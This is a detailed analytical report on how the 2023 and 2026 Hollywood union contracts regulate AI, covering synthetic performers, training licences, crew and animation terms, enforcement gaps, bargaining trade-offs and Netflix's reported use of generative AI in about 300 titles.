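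They would have to rely on something else, most obviously cost. A producer might argue that a cheap synthetic was of value to a small film because it let the film keep a scene it would otherwise have cut. The union could answer that savings are of value to the producer, not the film, and that a test satisfied by savings would let in almost any synthetic. The contract does not define the phrase, so an arbitrator may have to choose between these readings. The clause would restrict very little on the producer's reading, but would come close to banning synthetics in ordinary human roles on the union's.

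Even under the union's reading, studios would not necessarily use less AI. A studio that replaces a synthetic performer with a digital replica still generates the performance by computer, but it needs an actor's consent and will often have to pay that actor. The actors had asked for consent and payment requirements in 2023.

Producers also committed to what the Association of Talent Agents calls a "strict notice and bargaining schedule". Crabtree-Ireland expects the process, including any arbitration, to take roughly a month. That delay matters little for a leading role that a studio plans a year ahead, but it could be a serious obstacle for a director who discovers in the last week of shooting that a scene needs another character.

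If the union wins in arbitration, the damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. If they were capped at that amount, a studio that broke the rule would at worst pay later what it would have paid anyway. In this respect the clause is potentially harsher than the rejected "Tilly tax", a fee which Fortune (2026) described as making a synthetic actor cost as much as a real one. But a producer would have owed the tax every time it used a synthetic actor, whereas it owes damages only if the union brings a case and wins.

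The meaning of "significant additional value" is unclear. Crabtree-Ireland argues that this helps the clause, because companies do not know what it means either and "that uncertainty is itself a deterrent". In the same article, Ivy Kagen Bierman of the law firm Loeb & Loeb took a more modest view, expecting the clause to keep the two sides talking about real projects and help them agree on firmer terms in the next contract.

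Crabtree-Ireland's argument is plausible for now. A studio lawyer choosing between a human actor at a known price and a synthetic one with unknown liability has good reason to recommend the human. But the deterrent may not last. The first arbitration award will give producers some idea of what is allowed, and a union loss would encourage them to use synthetics. The uncertainty also affects the union, which has to decide whether to spend money on a case without a definition to rely on.

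It will also be hard to tell whether the deterrent works. Two studio sources told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. If major films still use human actors in 2027, the clause may be the reason, or the studios may never have wanted synthetic performers.

### Training on performances

The actors' 2026 clause on AI training closely resembles the writers', including the phrase "remuneration, if any". A producer must notify the union of a licence and discuss it on request only if the producer receives compensation, the other party is unaffiliated with the producer, and the AI system is public-facing and commercially available. The table applies these conditions to some likely arrangements.

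| Arrangement | Must the producer notify the union? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A studio sells an outside AI company the right to train a public video generator on its films | Yes | The licence meets every condition |
| A studio trains its own model on its films | No | It grants no licence to an outside party |
| A studio licenses films to an AI company in the same corporate group | No | The company is affiliated |
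| An outside company trains a private tool for one studio | No | The system is not public-facing |
| A studio lets an outside company train on its films for nothing | No | The studio receives no compensation |
| An AI company copies films without permission | No | The studio has granted no licence |

A swap would be harder to classify. If an AI company gave a studio free software in return for its films, the union could reasonably argue that the software was compensation.

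The clause's omission of private tools may matter most to working actors. A public video generator might compete with Hollywood from outside, but a model that a studio trains on its own library could produce background figures or minor characters for that studio's next series. The clause does not require the studio to tell the union about such a model. The union would be entitled to notice if the studio used the output as a synthetic performer, but by then the training would be finished.

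For the term of the 2023 contract, producers agreed to meet regularly with the union to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for performances used to train systems that create synthetic performers. Unlike the new duty, this one covered only training for synthetics, but it included a studio's own models because it did not depend on an outside licence. Like the writers and directors, the actors won twice-yearly meetings on AI, where their union could ask about private tools, subject to confidentiality agreements.

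Neither contract gives actors a right to refuse training or a set fee for it. RedShark News judged the writers' 2026 safeguards notably weaker than the actors', and pointed out that studios need not pay writers when their scripts train an AI model. The broader judgment is defensible, since writers have nothing like the test for synthetics. But training is a poor example of the difference, because the actors' terms have the same "if any" wording on payment for training and so don't guarantee it either.

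The actors' contract lacks one protection that the writers' contract has. The Writers Guild's contract expressly reserves the guild's right to argue that training AI on members' work is unlawful. SAG-AFTRA told members in 2023 that it had kept the same right but that its contract would not mention it. If a training dispute reaches an arbitrator, a studio will find it easier to argue that the actors accepted the practice than that the writers did.

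## Coverage and enforcement: the work and productions the AI clauses leave out

The three guilds' AI clauses protect writers, directors and actors. Editors, camera crews, designers, drivers and effects artists work under other contracts or under none. Studios may therefore have adopted AI mainly in jobs and places that the guilds' clauses don't cover, and much of the known use fits that explanation. But most Hollywood crew members do have AI terms, and those terms expressly allow studios to use the technology.

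### The crew contract

The crew union IATSE negotiates a Basic Agreement with the studios. It affects about 50,000 people in 13 West Coast locals, including editors, art directors and camera technicians, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* (2024). A separate agreement affects about 20,000 crew members across the country. The Basic Agreement runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2027, according to IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024).

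The central term of Article L, which covers AI in IATSE's contract, is that a "Producer may require employees to use any AI System" in their work. Unlike a writer, an editor has no right to refuse to use ChatGPT. If a studio tells an editor to assemble a rough cut with AI, the editor can ask for a consultation, which the studio must grant only if the production schedule leaves time.

In return, the crew won several protections. Anyone a studio assigns to operate an AI system stays under the union contract for that work. A studio may not make employees hand over their prompts in a way that displaces a covered worker, for example by using an illustrator's prompts to replace the illustrator. If someone sues an employee over AI output, the studio must pay for the defence, provided the employee followed its policies and was not grossly negligent.

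Crew members have a stronger right than actors to refuse scanning. A studio needs a crew member's consent to scan their face or voice for use in a film, and it may not make that consent a condition of employment. An actor who declines a scan can lose the job. The crew's right probably has little effect on studios, since they rarely want a camera technician's likeness.

The two sides agreed that training was the preferred way to deal with the impact of new technology, and that a committee would design the programmes. They seem not to have settled who would pay. The signed contract has only a bracketed note, "Discussion of funding mechanism for training", where the funding terms should be. IATSE's president signed that text in November 2025, more than a year after the AI terms took effect.

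A sideletter requires studios to negotiate over AI's effects on employees if the union asks, as the law already does. It also extends the "technological change" clauses in many locals' contracts to the locals that had none. However, a studio may test an AI system on real productions "on a temporary basis" without triggering those clauses, and the sideletter sets no time limit. A studio could use a dialogue-cleanup tool for a whole season and classify that use as a test, and the union would have to show that testing was no longer the main purpose.

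Unlike the directors' contract, Article L does not promise that a person will do any particular job. If one editor with AI can do the work of two, the studio can hire just one, subject to any bargaining over the effects. IATSE can fairly reply that the remaining editor will still have union pay and a union health plan, which might not be true if the studio sent the work to a non-union AI company. Protecting that pay and coverage is a reasonable aim for a union, but it gives studios no reason to use less AI.

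### Drivers and location managers

The Teamsters and allied unions settled six contracts in July 2024, covering roughly 7,600 workers. The contracts included terms on AI and autonomous vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood Teamsters and other crew unions reach tentative deals with studios* (2024). But Teamsters Local 399's *Memorandum of Agreement of August 1, 2024* (2024), which covers drivers, has no AI clause, and neither does the local's memorandum of the same date for location managers. The unions and studios may have put those terms in a separate document.

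Location managers have good reason to want such terms. An establishing shot is a wide view that shows where a scene takes place. Filming one on a real street requires someone to find the street and arrange access, and drivers to bring the equipment. A studio that generates the shot needs neither. The location managers' memorandum covers much smaller changes in technology, such as the use of drones, for which it specifies who must give approval, but it doesn't cover generated images that replace filming on location.

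Both Teamsters contracts expire on 31 July 2027, the same day as IATSE's Basic Agreement. The three guilds' contracts will still be in force then, so crew members will probably have the next chance to strike lawfully over AI in Hollywood.

### Animation and visual effects

The Animation Guild, an IATSE local with its own contract, reached a deal in November 2024 that included "notification and consultation provisions" on AI, according to Animation Magazine's *The Animation Guild Reaches Tentative Agreement with AMPTP* (2024). Sarto's *The Animation Guild Approves New AMPTP Contract* describes these as written notice and a chance to discuss with the production team whether other tools could be used instead. Animators can't opt out of using generative AI or prevent studios from training it on their work, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*.

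Some members thought this too weak, but the guild's executive board unanimously recommended the contract, calling it the strongest in a decade, in a statement carried by Animation Magazine (2024). Members ratified the 2024–2027 agreement with 76.1% of the vote, according to Bleeding Cool's *The Animation Guild (TAG) Members Vote to Ratify New 3-Year AMPTP Deal*. Animators therefore have less control over AI than writers do, although generated images compete with animators' work at least as directly as generated text competes with scripts.

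Visual-effects artists have the least protection because most of them in the United States have no union contract. In autumn 2023 the in-house effects crews at Marvel and then at Walt Disney Pictures voted to join IATSE, but together they numbered fewer than a hundred people, and studios send most effects work to outside companies, many of them in Canada, Britain or India. Article L also confirms that producers may keep using established digital technologies, including visual effects, as they have in the past.

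### Eight tasks, and what AI use requires

The table shows the minimum that a studio bound by all these contracts would owe if it used AI on an American production in late 2026. "Nothing" means the AI clauses impose no duty.

| Task | Who usually does it | Main agreement | What the use of AI requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script draft | Writers | WGA | Disclosure to any writer hired to revise it, and payment for a first draft |
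| Storyboard | Storyboard artists | Animation Guild for animation; IATSE for live action | Written notice and consultation in animation; consultation on request in live action |
| Crowd scene | Background actors and effects artists | SAG-AFTRA for the actors; often none for the artists | Consent for an extra's replica; notice and bargaining for a synthetic in a human role; nothing for copies of extras the crew has filmed |
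| Establishing shot | Location managers, drivers and camera crew | Teamsters, IATSE and DGA | Consultation with the director, and with IATSE crew on request; nothing in the Teamsters memoranda |
| Face or lip alteration | Effects artists, working on an actor's performance | SAG-AFTRA for the actor; often none for the artists | The actor's consent, unless the change stays close to the script the actor received or another exemption applies |
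| Dubbing | Voice actors, often abroad | SAG-AFTRA for the original actor; local contracts for foreign voice actors | Nothing yet; the original actor's consent if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Editing | Editors | IATSE, with DGA rights for the director | Consultation with the director on creative uses, and with the editor on request |
| Promotional clips | Marketing staff and outside agencies | Varies; often none | Usually nothing for recutting existing footage; the actors' rules may apply to a new performance |

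In the table, only actors can veto a use of AI, and only when the studio wants to copy or change their own face, voice or performance. Payment is also rare. A studio must always pay when it hires a writer to revise an AI-drafted script, and often when it uses an actor's replica. For storyboards, establishing shots and editing, the studio has to do no more than discuss its use of AI.

The examples Netflix (2026) gave its shareholders were enhanced crowds, historical battle sequences and establishing shots, which come mostly from the less protected rows. Netflix also reported that its AI work was most concentrated in post-production, where editors can ask for a consultation and effects artists often have no contract. This is what one would expect if the clauses had steered studios towards unprotected work.

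One would also expect it if they had influenced nobody, since crowds and battles are expensive to film and were already partly digital before 2023. Netflix added that without generative AI some productions would have had to leave out key shots. If so, those shots may not have taken a day's work from any extras or drivers, and even a strict rule against replacing people might have allowed them.

A better test is to compare tasks that are technically similar but protected differently. Dubbing and altering an actor's lips to fit new lines are a promising pair, since both can involve changing a recorded face and voice. Until July 2027, a studio generally needs an actor's consent for substantially new lines in English, but not for a Spanish translation. If studios used AI far more for dubbing translations than for adding new English lines, the consent rule would be a likely cause. The case would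 be stronger if dubbing with replicas then became less common in films that start shooting after the rule changes.

### Productions abroad

Of the three productions that Netflix named, only The American Experiment is American. Glory was made in India and Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri in Brazil. The Eternaut, Netflix's first series to use the technology, was Argentine.

An Indian extra working for an Indian producer generally has no claim under SAG-AFTRA's contract, even if the series appears on Netflix in Los Angeles, though local law or a local union may impose other conditions. But SAG-AFTRA tells its members to work only under a union contract, even abroad, so an American star on a Brazilian set could have replica rights that the rest of the cast lacks.

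These titles do not show that Netflix took its AI work abroad to avoid the guilds. Netflix makes series and films in more than 50 countries, and non-English titles account for more than a third of its viewing. If half its productions were foreign, three picked at random would include at least two foreign ones half the time. Netflix also did not pick these titles at random, since a company writing to shareholders around the world has reason to show geographical range. A country-by-country comparison of all the titles on which it used AI with its total output would be much more informative.

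Despite its small numbers, the American example shows that Netflix could use generative AI for this kind of work at home. Under the terms in the table, a generated establishing shot for an American series would have required a consultation or two, so Netflix would have avoided little by going to Brazil. Foreign production may have made adoption easier in other ways, such as lower costs or less hostile publicity.

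### Outside vendors and companies that have not signed

A studio can also use AI indirectly, by buying finished shots from another company. The drivers' memorandum restates a subcontracting rule that refers to IATSE's crafts as well as the Teamsters'. A studio may send out a type of work that studios have not previously sent out in only two cases. In the first, the studio notifies the unions and the vendor's labour costs are no lower than the union contracts would require. In the second, the studio "lacks the requisite technology, facilities or equipment" to do the work itself.

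That alternative long predates the current AI tools, but it suits them well. A studio without its own video generator could hire an AI company to make a street scene, arguing that it lacks the technology to generate one itself. The union could answer that the real work is providing a picture of a street, which the studio's own crew can do with a camera. The outcome would probably depend on how broadly an arbitrator defined "the work". In 2024 the unions won advance notice even for types of work that studios already subcontracted. The notice helps them see where jobs are going but gives them no new power to stop the transfer.

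Companies that have signed no union contract have even more freedom. An AI start-up, for example, can make a whole film with synthetic actors without having to notify SAG-AFTRA, though it would have trouble hiring union members, and a studio that financed the film might have obligations of its own. A small producer outside the AMPTP can also come under IATSE's contract by hiring its crew through a payroll company that has signed it. The payroll company then counts as the producer and is responsible for compliance, which is awkward when the client decides how AI is used.

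Micro-dramas are a gap in the actors' contract. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a studio making one now would fall under looser new-media terms, with negotiable pay and fewer of the usual conditions. If studios move beyond experiments, SAG-AFTRA may ask to discuss proper terms. If those talks fail, the 2026 contract lets the union publish recommendations for actors who negotiate individually. The weakest terms therefore apply to a format in which Chinese producers already replace actors with AI.

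The crew union, IATSE, can learn about in-house tools more easily than the guilds can, because the guilds' training-licence notices don't cover them. Under Article L, each company must meet IATSE quarterly, if the union asks, and identify the significant AI technologies it uses or intends to use that may affect the crew, including private tools. No more than eight union representatives may attend, and each must sign a confidentiality agreement, so they may know about a new editing system months before they can warn the editors. At the industry-wide meetings, the studios have to discuss only public information.

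Actors gained one protection that may limit in-house AI training. Since July 2026, producers can use audition recordings only for casting. A studio that trained a model on audition tapes would appear to break that rule, even though the clause doesn't mention AI.

### The enforcement record

Few disputes over the film and television AI clauses seem to have become public. The best-known AI complaint by a Hollywood union since the strikes is an unfair-labour-practice charge that SAG-AFTRA filed in May 2025 over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game Fortnite. The family of James Earl Jones, the actor who made the voice famous, had agreed to its use. The union complained that the company had replaced work covered by the union's contract without giving notice or bargaining. The charge is only an allegation and arose under a different contract, but it shows that an actor's consent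 does not settle what a company owes the union.

The lack of public cases is some evidence that no union has won a major victory. A union that won large damages over a synthetic actor would have good reason to announce it, to deter other producers and reassure its members. The lack of cases is weaker evidence about small settlements, because unions and studios resolve many grievances privately and arbitrators' awards often stay unpublished. An actor who received two extra days' pay for an unauthorized replica might never appear in any public record.

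The silence is also not evidence that studios have complied. A union can challenge only the breaches it discovers, and some are much easier to discover than others. Actors can watch the finished film and notice themselves speaking lines they never read. A writer who receives an AI-generated outline may not be able to recognize it if the studio doesn't disclose its origin. A generated face in a stadium crowd, made by an overseas vendor, could go unnoticed. The "don't ask, don't tell" habit that Peter Woodbridge described to The Economist would hide breaches as well as lawful uses.

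There may also have been little to enforce. If synthetic performers are still hypothetical, as studio sources told TheWrap, no studio has had to notify the union of one. The test of "significant additional value" has applied only since July 2026, and the duties to report training licences are almost as new. Even a union that found a breach in the first week might not have an arbitration award by December. The 2023 rules on replicas have been in force for three years, so a lack of reported disputes about them is more significant than a lack of disputes about the newer terms.

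Even when a union proves a breach, the remedies are limited. Crew members can take violations of Article L to arbitration, but the arbitrator has "no authority to prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System" or its output. The actors' contract likewise limits remedies to money. If a studio refused to consult an editor about an AI tool, the editor could have a valid claim but collect almost nothing, because the editor would have to show the monetary value of a consultation whose results the studio could have ignored.

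The unions hold some of the missing evidence. SAG-AFTRA could, without naming the productions, publish how many notices of synthetic use it receives each year. Even a count of zero would be informative.

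## The bargaining record: why the unions settled for conditions on AI use

The guilds had their first chance to tighten these clauses in 2026, when all three contracts expired within about two months. The writers and actors could also have lawfully struck over AI for the first time since 2023, but neither did. A walkout by the actors "never seemed to be in the cards", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026).

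The actors began negotiating first. AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) dates the start of their talks to 9 February. The talks paused in mid-March so that the studios could negotiate with the writers, whose contract expired sooner.

| Union | Talks in 2026 | Result of the members' vote | New contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | 9 February to 15 March; 27 April to 2 May | 91.42% in favour (4 June) | 30 June 2030 |
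| WGA | Mid-March to 4 April | 90.38% in favour (24 April) | 1 May 2030 |
| DGA | 11 May to 9 June | "Overwhelmingly" in favour, without figures (26 June) | 30 June 2030 |

The studios had changed their approach since 2023, when the writers' guild cited the AMPTP's refusal to discuss serious AI protections as a major reason for striking. The AMPTP had a new president, Greg Hessinger, who had once run the Screen Actors Guild. Its first proposal to the writers included a large increase in health contributions, according to TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*. John August, who co-chaired the writers' negotiating committee, said the companies "came ready to talk on day one". In return, the studios wanted a contract longer than the usual three years.

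The order of the talks probably helped the studios get a four-year term. The writers' guild urgently needed money for its health plan, and once it had accepted four years, the studios could present that term to the other unions as the standard, a tactic known as pattern bargaining. TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* reported that labour insiders had expected the actors to balk because SAG-AFTRA negotiates several contracts that influence one another. But the actors accepted the same term within a month of the writers' deal.

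### Two payments the studios refused

The "Tilly tax", named after the AI character Tilly Norwood, was a proposed charge on synthetic performers. A producer who used one would pay into a union fund what a union actor would have earned for the role. For a $20,000 role, the producer would pay $20,000 plus the cost of generating the performer. During the break in talks, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told a labour summit: "We’ve got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans" (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*).

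Even a tax at that rate would have left producers some savings, because a synthetic performer needs no flights, hotel or costume fittings. A producer who generates the whole scene also saves on the crew.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The actors instead got a "significant additional value" test, backed by mandatory notice, bargaining and arbitration. The bargaining window lasts about 26 days, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*. In an AFP interview published by The News as *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland conceded that the new process falls slightly short of a complete ban but called it "a very strong disincentive".

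The studios' reason for refusing the tax is odd, because if they had no plans to use synthetics, the tax would have cost them nothing. They may have wanted to keep the option of cheap synthetics, or feared that a price set before anyone understood the market would be hard to change later. Either would be a sensible business reason, but it would mean the studios thought they might use synthetics before 2030.

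The writers got much the same answer when they sought payment for licences that let AI companies train on their scripts. The AMPTP cited the recent collapse of Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI as evidence that the studios had not yet worked out how to earn money from such licences. The guild settled for notice and a meeting, and the directors won no fee either.

This refusal is easier to defend. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that the law on fair use in AI training was still unsettled, and that the studios were unlikely to make another major move on licensing until their lawyers were confident about the law. If AI companies could lawfully train on films without permission, the studios would earn little from licensing, and a share of that revenue would be worth little to the writers.

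In 2023 the studios thought it was too early to address AI and preferred to wait until 2026, according to Fortune (2023). The writers struck and got AI terms. In 2026 the studios again argued that the matter was premature, but nobody struck, and they set no fee. The demands were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the studios will drop this argument when keeping it up becomes expensive enough.

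### Health plans and pensions

In its summary of the deal, the Writers Guild of America calls its health fund "a key focus" of the talks. The fund had lost $122 million in 2023 and 2024. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* attributes the loss to rising costs and a shortage of work resulting from the writers' strike. Writers qualified for coverage at $46,759 in annual earnings, but a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for contributions to match the average cost of care.

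The guild expects the new contract to bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. Most of the rest comes from the guild's parental leave fund. The company money comes to about $6,400 a year for each of the guild's roughly 11,000 members. When the guild last sought higher contributions, in 2017, it won an estimated $66 million over three years.

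Writers will also pay more for health coverage. From 2027, a single writer in the main plan will pay a monthly premium of $75 instead of nothing, and the most a writer can owe for in-network care in a year will rise from $1,000 to $2,500. In July 2027, the earnings threshold for coverage will rise to $53,773. Low (2026) reports in *The WGA Deal's 'Cruelest Cut'* that several members were seriously considering a no vote and more than one complained of "sticker shock".

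The health fund also made a strike over AI riskier for the writers. Companies pay into the fund in proportion to what writers earn, so a long strike would have cut its income while members still needed care. The guild would have had to endanger the health plan it was trying to save in order to win a fee on licences that no studio was about to sign.

The writers reportedly accepted a fourth contract year in exchange for health money, and they kept every AI protection they had won in 2023. Their demand for a licence fee stalled early in the talks, but none of the insiders' accounts in TheWrap describes the guild as dropping it in exchange for health contributions. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* therefore goes further than the evidence when it suggests that the writers traded AI enforcement for the health money.

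The actors' equivalent was a pension merger. The Screen Actors Guild and the broadcasting union AFTRA had combined in 2012 but kept separate retirement plans, so an actor could earn enough across both to qualify for a pension but not enough in either to receive one. SAG-AFTRA expects the merger, due by early 2028, to give pensions to nearly 1,000 more members a year. The studios agreed to raise their contribution rate by one percentage point to support the merger.

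The actors' minimum rates go up by an ordinary 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year of the contract that ended the strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The directors won a 24.4% increase in studio health contributions and a promise that senior executives would lobby for a federal tax incentive for filming in the United States. All three unions were therefore asking for AI terms alongside benefits whose value their members could judge much more easily.

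### Four years without a strike

The AMPTP made a longer period of "labor peace" its top priority in the 2026 talks, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. Three-year contracts had been Hollywood's custom since the 1940s, although August pointed out that the writers accepted four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s before returning to three. The three-year contracts let the unions revisit their terms as television, home video and streaming changed how studios made money.

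Under the old custom, the three guilds could have struck in 2029 instead of 2030. An extra year matters more when the technology changes quickly. Between 2025 and 2026, Netflix went from its first title made with generative AI to about 300. Crabtree-Ireland says ChatGPT, released in November 2022, turned AI from a theoretical concern into an immediate crisis within a few months. If a comparable advance came in early 2027, the actors would have to wait more than three years to strike over it.

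By then AI use would no longer be hypothetical, which would remove the studios' stated objection to regulating it. But the unions would be asking the studios to pay for something already built into their budgets and schedules, and the studios would have more to lose by agreeing.

Until 2030, the actors can at least take a dispute over a synthetic performer to arbitration, but the writers have no comparable way to press for a fee for AI training.

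The studios argued that an extra year without strikes would give them the security to make more films and series, which supporters of the longer term saw as a benefit for union members. Christopher Nolan, president of the directors' union, told members that four years was "both appropriate and necessary" to provide stability while the industry was contracting, the Miami Herald reported. But if the studios do not increase production, the unions will not be able to strike over that either.

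### The ratification votes

Including turnout changes the comparison between actors' votes on the 2026 contract and on the one that ended their strike. The yes votes alone suggest that actors were much happier with the 2026 contract. The table's figures for 2020 and 2023 come from TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With 78% in Favor*, and those for 2026 come from TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The last two columns are turnout multiplied by each side's share of the vote.

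| Year | Turnout | Yes, among voters | Yes, among eligible members | No, among eligible members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27% | 74% | About 20% | About 7% |
| 2023 | 38.15% | 78.33% | About 30% | About 8% |
| 2026 | 19.25% | 91.42% | About 18% | Under 2% |

Fewer than one in five eligible actors voted for the 2026 contract, down from three in ten in 2023. But the no vote fell more sharply, by about four fifths. Turnout in 2023 was the highest for any contract vote in SAG-AFTRA's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023). The share of eligible actors who voted yes in 2026 looks fairly normal compared with 2020, when there had been no strike.

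RedShark News questioned how much of a mandate a 19% turnout gives the union. That is a fair question, but the turnout figure doesn't show why actors didn't vote. Some may have been content, resigned, sure of the result, or no longer looking for film work. Opponents could vote as easily as supporters, so there is no reason to count the 81% who didn't vote as silent critics of the AI terms.

A yes vote is nearly as hard to interpret. Members had to accept or reject the AI terms, pay rises and pension merger as one package, and rejection could have meant more talks and perhaps a strike. Someone who voted yes for the pension may have disliked the rules on synthetics. A survey of members, including those who didn't vote, would measure their views on AI much better than the ballot does.

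Turnout among writers also fell. Their 2026 contract passed by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). That is a turnout of at most 43%. In 2023, about 9,000 writers voted, Screen Daily reported.

### Members who opposed the deals

Opposition to the AI terms was most visible among actors in 2023. Some campaigned under the hashtag #SAGAFTRAVoteNo, arguing that studios could hire only performers who agreed to a digital replica. Some wanted to ban synthetic performers outright. Brock Powell, a voice artist who voted no, feared that stunt performers and voice actors would lose work to replicas of celebrities, and doubted the promise that the union would do better in three years. He told the Los Angeles Times that it becomes very hard to win back things "given away in prior contracts."

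Other actors saw the same terms as a gain. Jessica Brown, a background actor who had been scanned for a Marvel production during the pandemic, voted yes because of the AI protections for extras. During the campaign, someone made a deepfake video in which Crabtree-Ireland appeared to lie about the contract, and tens of thousands of people saw it.

In 2026 some actors again warned that the test for synthetic performers would barely constrain the studios, and that a four-year contract was too long. But SAG-AFTRA's national board backed the deal with 89% support, and the dissent there was about the pension merger. Peter Antico, a former candidate for union office, led the opposition to the merger, which he called a "recipe for disaster".

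The complaints Low reported from writers were mainly about health costs. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a left-wing outlet that opposed the deal, also objected that it "does not stop the use of AI to slash jobs". That is correct, but the outlet wrongly described the training licences as union-approved, since the guild cannot veto them.

### Could the unions have won a ban?

Many writers thought they lacked the leverage to ask for more. Marc Guggenheim, who created several superhero series, told Low that the guild had relied on the threat of a strike for at least 20 years and "we obviously didn’t have that this year". Union-covered television writing jobs had fallen by 1,319 between 2023 and 2024. The guild's western branch was also facing a strike by its own staff, whose demands included AI protections.

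The union's weakness explains only part of the settlement. The studios had little reason to offer record health contributions to a union they thought couldn't harm them. Handel had thought they might exploit the state of the industry and refuse to discuss anything except the health plan. Crabtree-Ireland attributes the change in tone to management's memory of 2023. A chief negotiator has an interest in saying that a strike worked, but the studios' willingness to pay for a fourth contract year supports his claim. They wanted protection against a strike even though the writers were in a poor position to call one.

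Consent and pay were largely what the actors had wanted from the start. Crabtree-Ireland says the union has held since before the 2023 talks that performers must control the terms of any AI use involving their face, voice, body or performance. Even the Tilly tax would have charged for the use of synthetic performers without banning them. The writers came to this position later. By 2026 their guild had decided that its existing protections needed little change, and its main new AI demand was for payment. This preference explains why neither union made a ban its main demand in 2026, but not why both accepted less money than they had sought.

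Crabtree-Ireland also argues that a complete ban on synthetics would have been unenforceable against AI companies outside the union's contracts, and that the studios legitimately feared competing with those companies. The enforcement argument is the weaker one, because SAG-AFTRA could still enforce a ban against Disney or Netflix, just as it enforces its pay rates against them while non-union producers pay less. The fear of competition is the main obstacle because it gives the studios a strong reason to refuse a ban.

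The directors won a narrow ban on AI in 2023, when the studios promised not to assign directors' duties to it, although TheWrap later called an outright ban "impossible for any union to negotiate". The studios probably gave up little, since there is no sign that they wanted to make films without directors. They would give up much more by agreeing to a ban on AI for crowds, effects or cheap minor characters.

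The writers' strike is the best evidence that the unions could not win a broad ban. The writers demanded something close to one in 2023, stopped work for 148 days and still did not get it. They may have given up the ban in exchange for better pay and staffing, so the strike doesn't prove that no union could ever win one. But the unions' weakness in 2026 poorly explains the lack of a ban, because the writers had failed to win one when they were much stronger. Weakness better explains the lack of fees on synthetics and training, which the studios could refuse in 2026 without much fear of a strike.

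## Company and producer reports: how far AI spread and what it saved

The guild contracts of 2023 and 2026 allowed studios to use AI in most of the work on a film, provided they notified, consulted or paid the people the contracts specified. In a letter to shareholders on 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the actors' new contract took effect, Netflix reported that its creative partners had used generative AI in roughly 300 of its titles that year, with more of this work in post-production than at any other stage.

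That figure is the best single piece of evidence for Stenlund's statement that AI has become a common tool in Hollywood, but it is vague.

### What Netflix counted

Netflix did not say how much AI a title must use to be counted. The letter describes use at every stage from concept and pre-visualization (rough mock-ups of planned shots) to delivery. In October, Sung Q Lee, a Netflix production executive for Asia-Pacific, gave a similar list at the Busan film festival. It included production design, set-dressing ideas, editing and visual effects, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026). On the broadest reading, a series would count if a designer used one AI-generated picture to show the director an idea for a set, even if no AI-generated material appeared on screen.

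This makes it hard to measure growth since 2025. When Netflix announced its first use of generative AI that year, in *The Eternaut*, it meant footage that viewers could see on screen, as Forrester's *Netflix Q3 2025 Earnings* (2025) noted. The 2026 figure includes work that never reaches the screen, so some of the apparent jump from one title to 300 may be work that nobody counted before. Use on screen has certainly grown as well. By October 2025, Netflix (2025) was telling shareholders about AI that made actors look younger in *Happy Gilmore 2*.

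Netflix also left out the total number of titles its partners worked on in the period, so the share that used AI is unknown. The 300 titles would be half of a total of 600 but only a fifth of 1,500. It is also unclear whether all 300 had been released, since the letter refers to titles on which people used AI in 2026, which could include films not released until 2027.

The share of AI footage in each title is missing too, but Gerut (2026) reports in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that The American Experiment, a five-episode documentary series, has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. If the episodes run for about 50 minutes each, that is roughly 7% of the series. Netflix chose this title to show investors what the technology can do, so the typical share is probably smaller.

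Netflix executives were probably still using the July figure in the autumn. Lee said "about 300" at Busan, but the count would have passed 400 by then if it had kept growing at the pace of the first half of the year. The A.V. Club understood Lee's figure to cover the past few years, whereas the July letter gave it for 2026 alone. *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* (Stout, 2026) covers the October shareholder letter and earnings call but doesn't mention a newer figure.

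Even on the weakest reading of the figure, someone on each of about 300 productions was willing to use AI for something, which is bad news for anyone who hoped film-makers would refuse it. Ritwik Kumar, Netflix's vice president of AI strategy, told Lazzaro (2026), in *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming*, that the company does not require producers to use AI or any particular tool. If so, the kind of people who might have been expected to resist AI made most of the decisions to use it.

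Some film-makers resist AI. Guillermo del Toro, who directed Frankenstein for Netflix, said in 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI. A director that famous can refuse. A less famous producer may find that the approved budget pays for a battle scene only if AI generates the army, so the producer has a reason to use AI even if Netflix doesn't require it.

### InterPositive and Netflix's own tools

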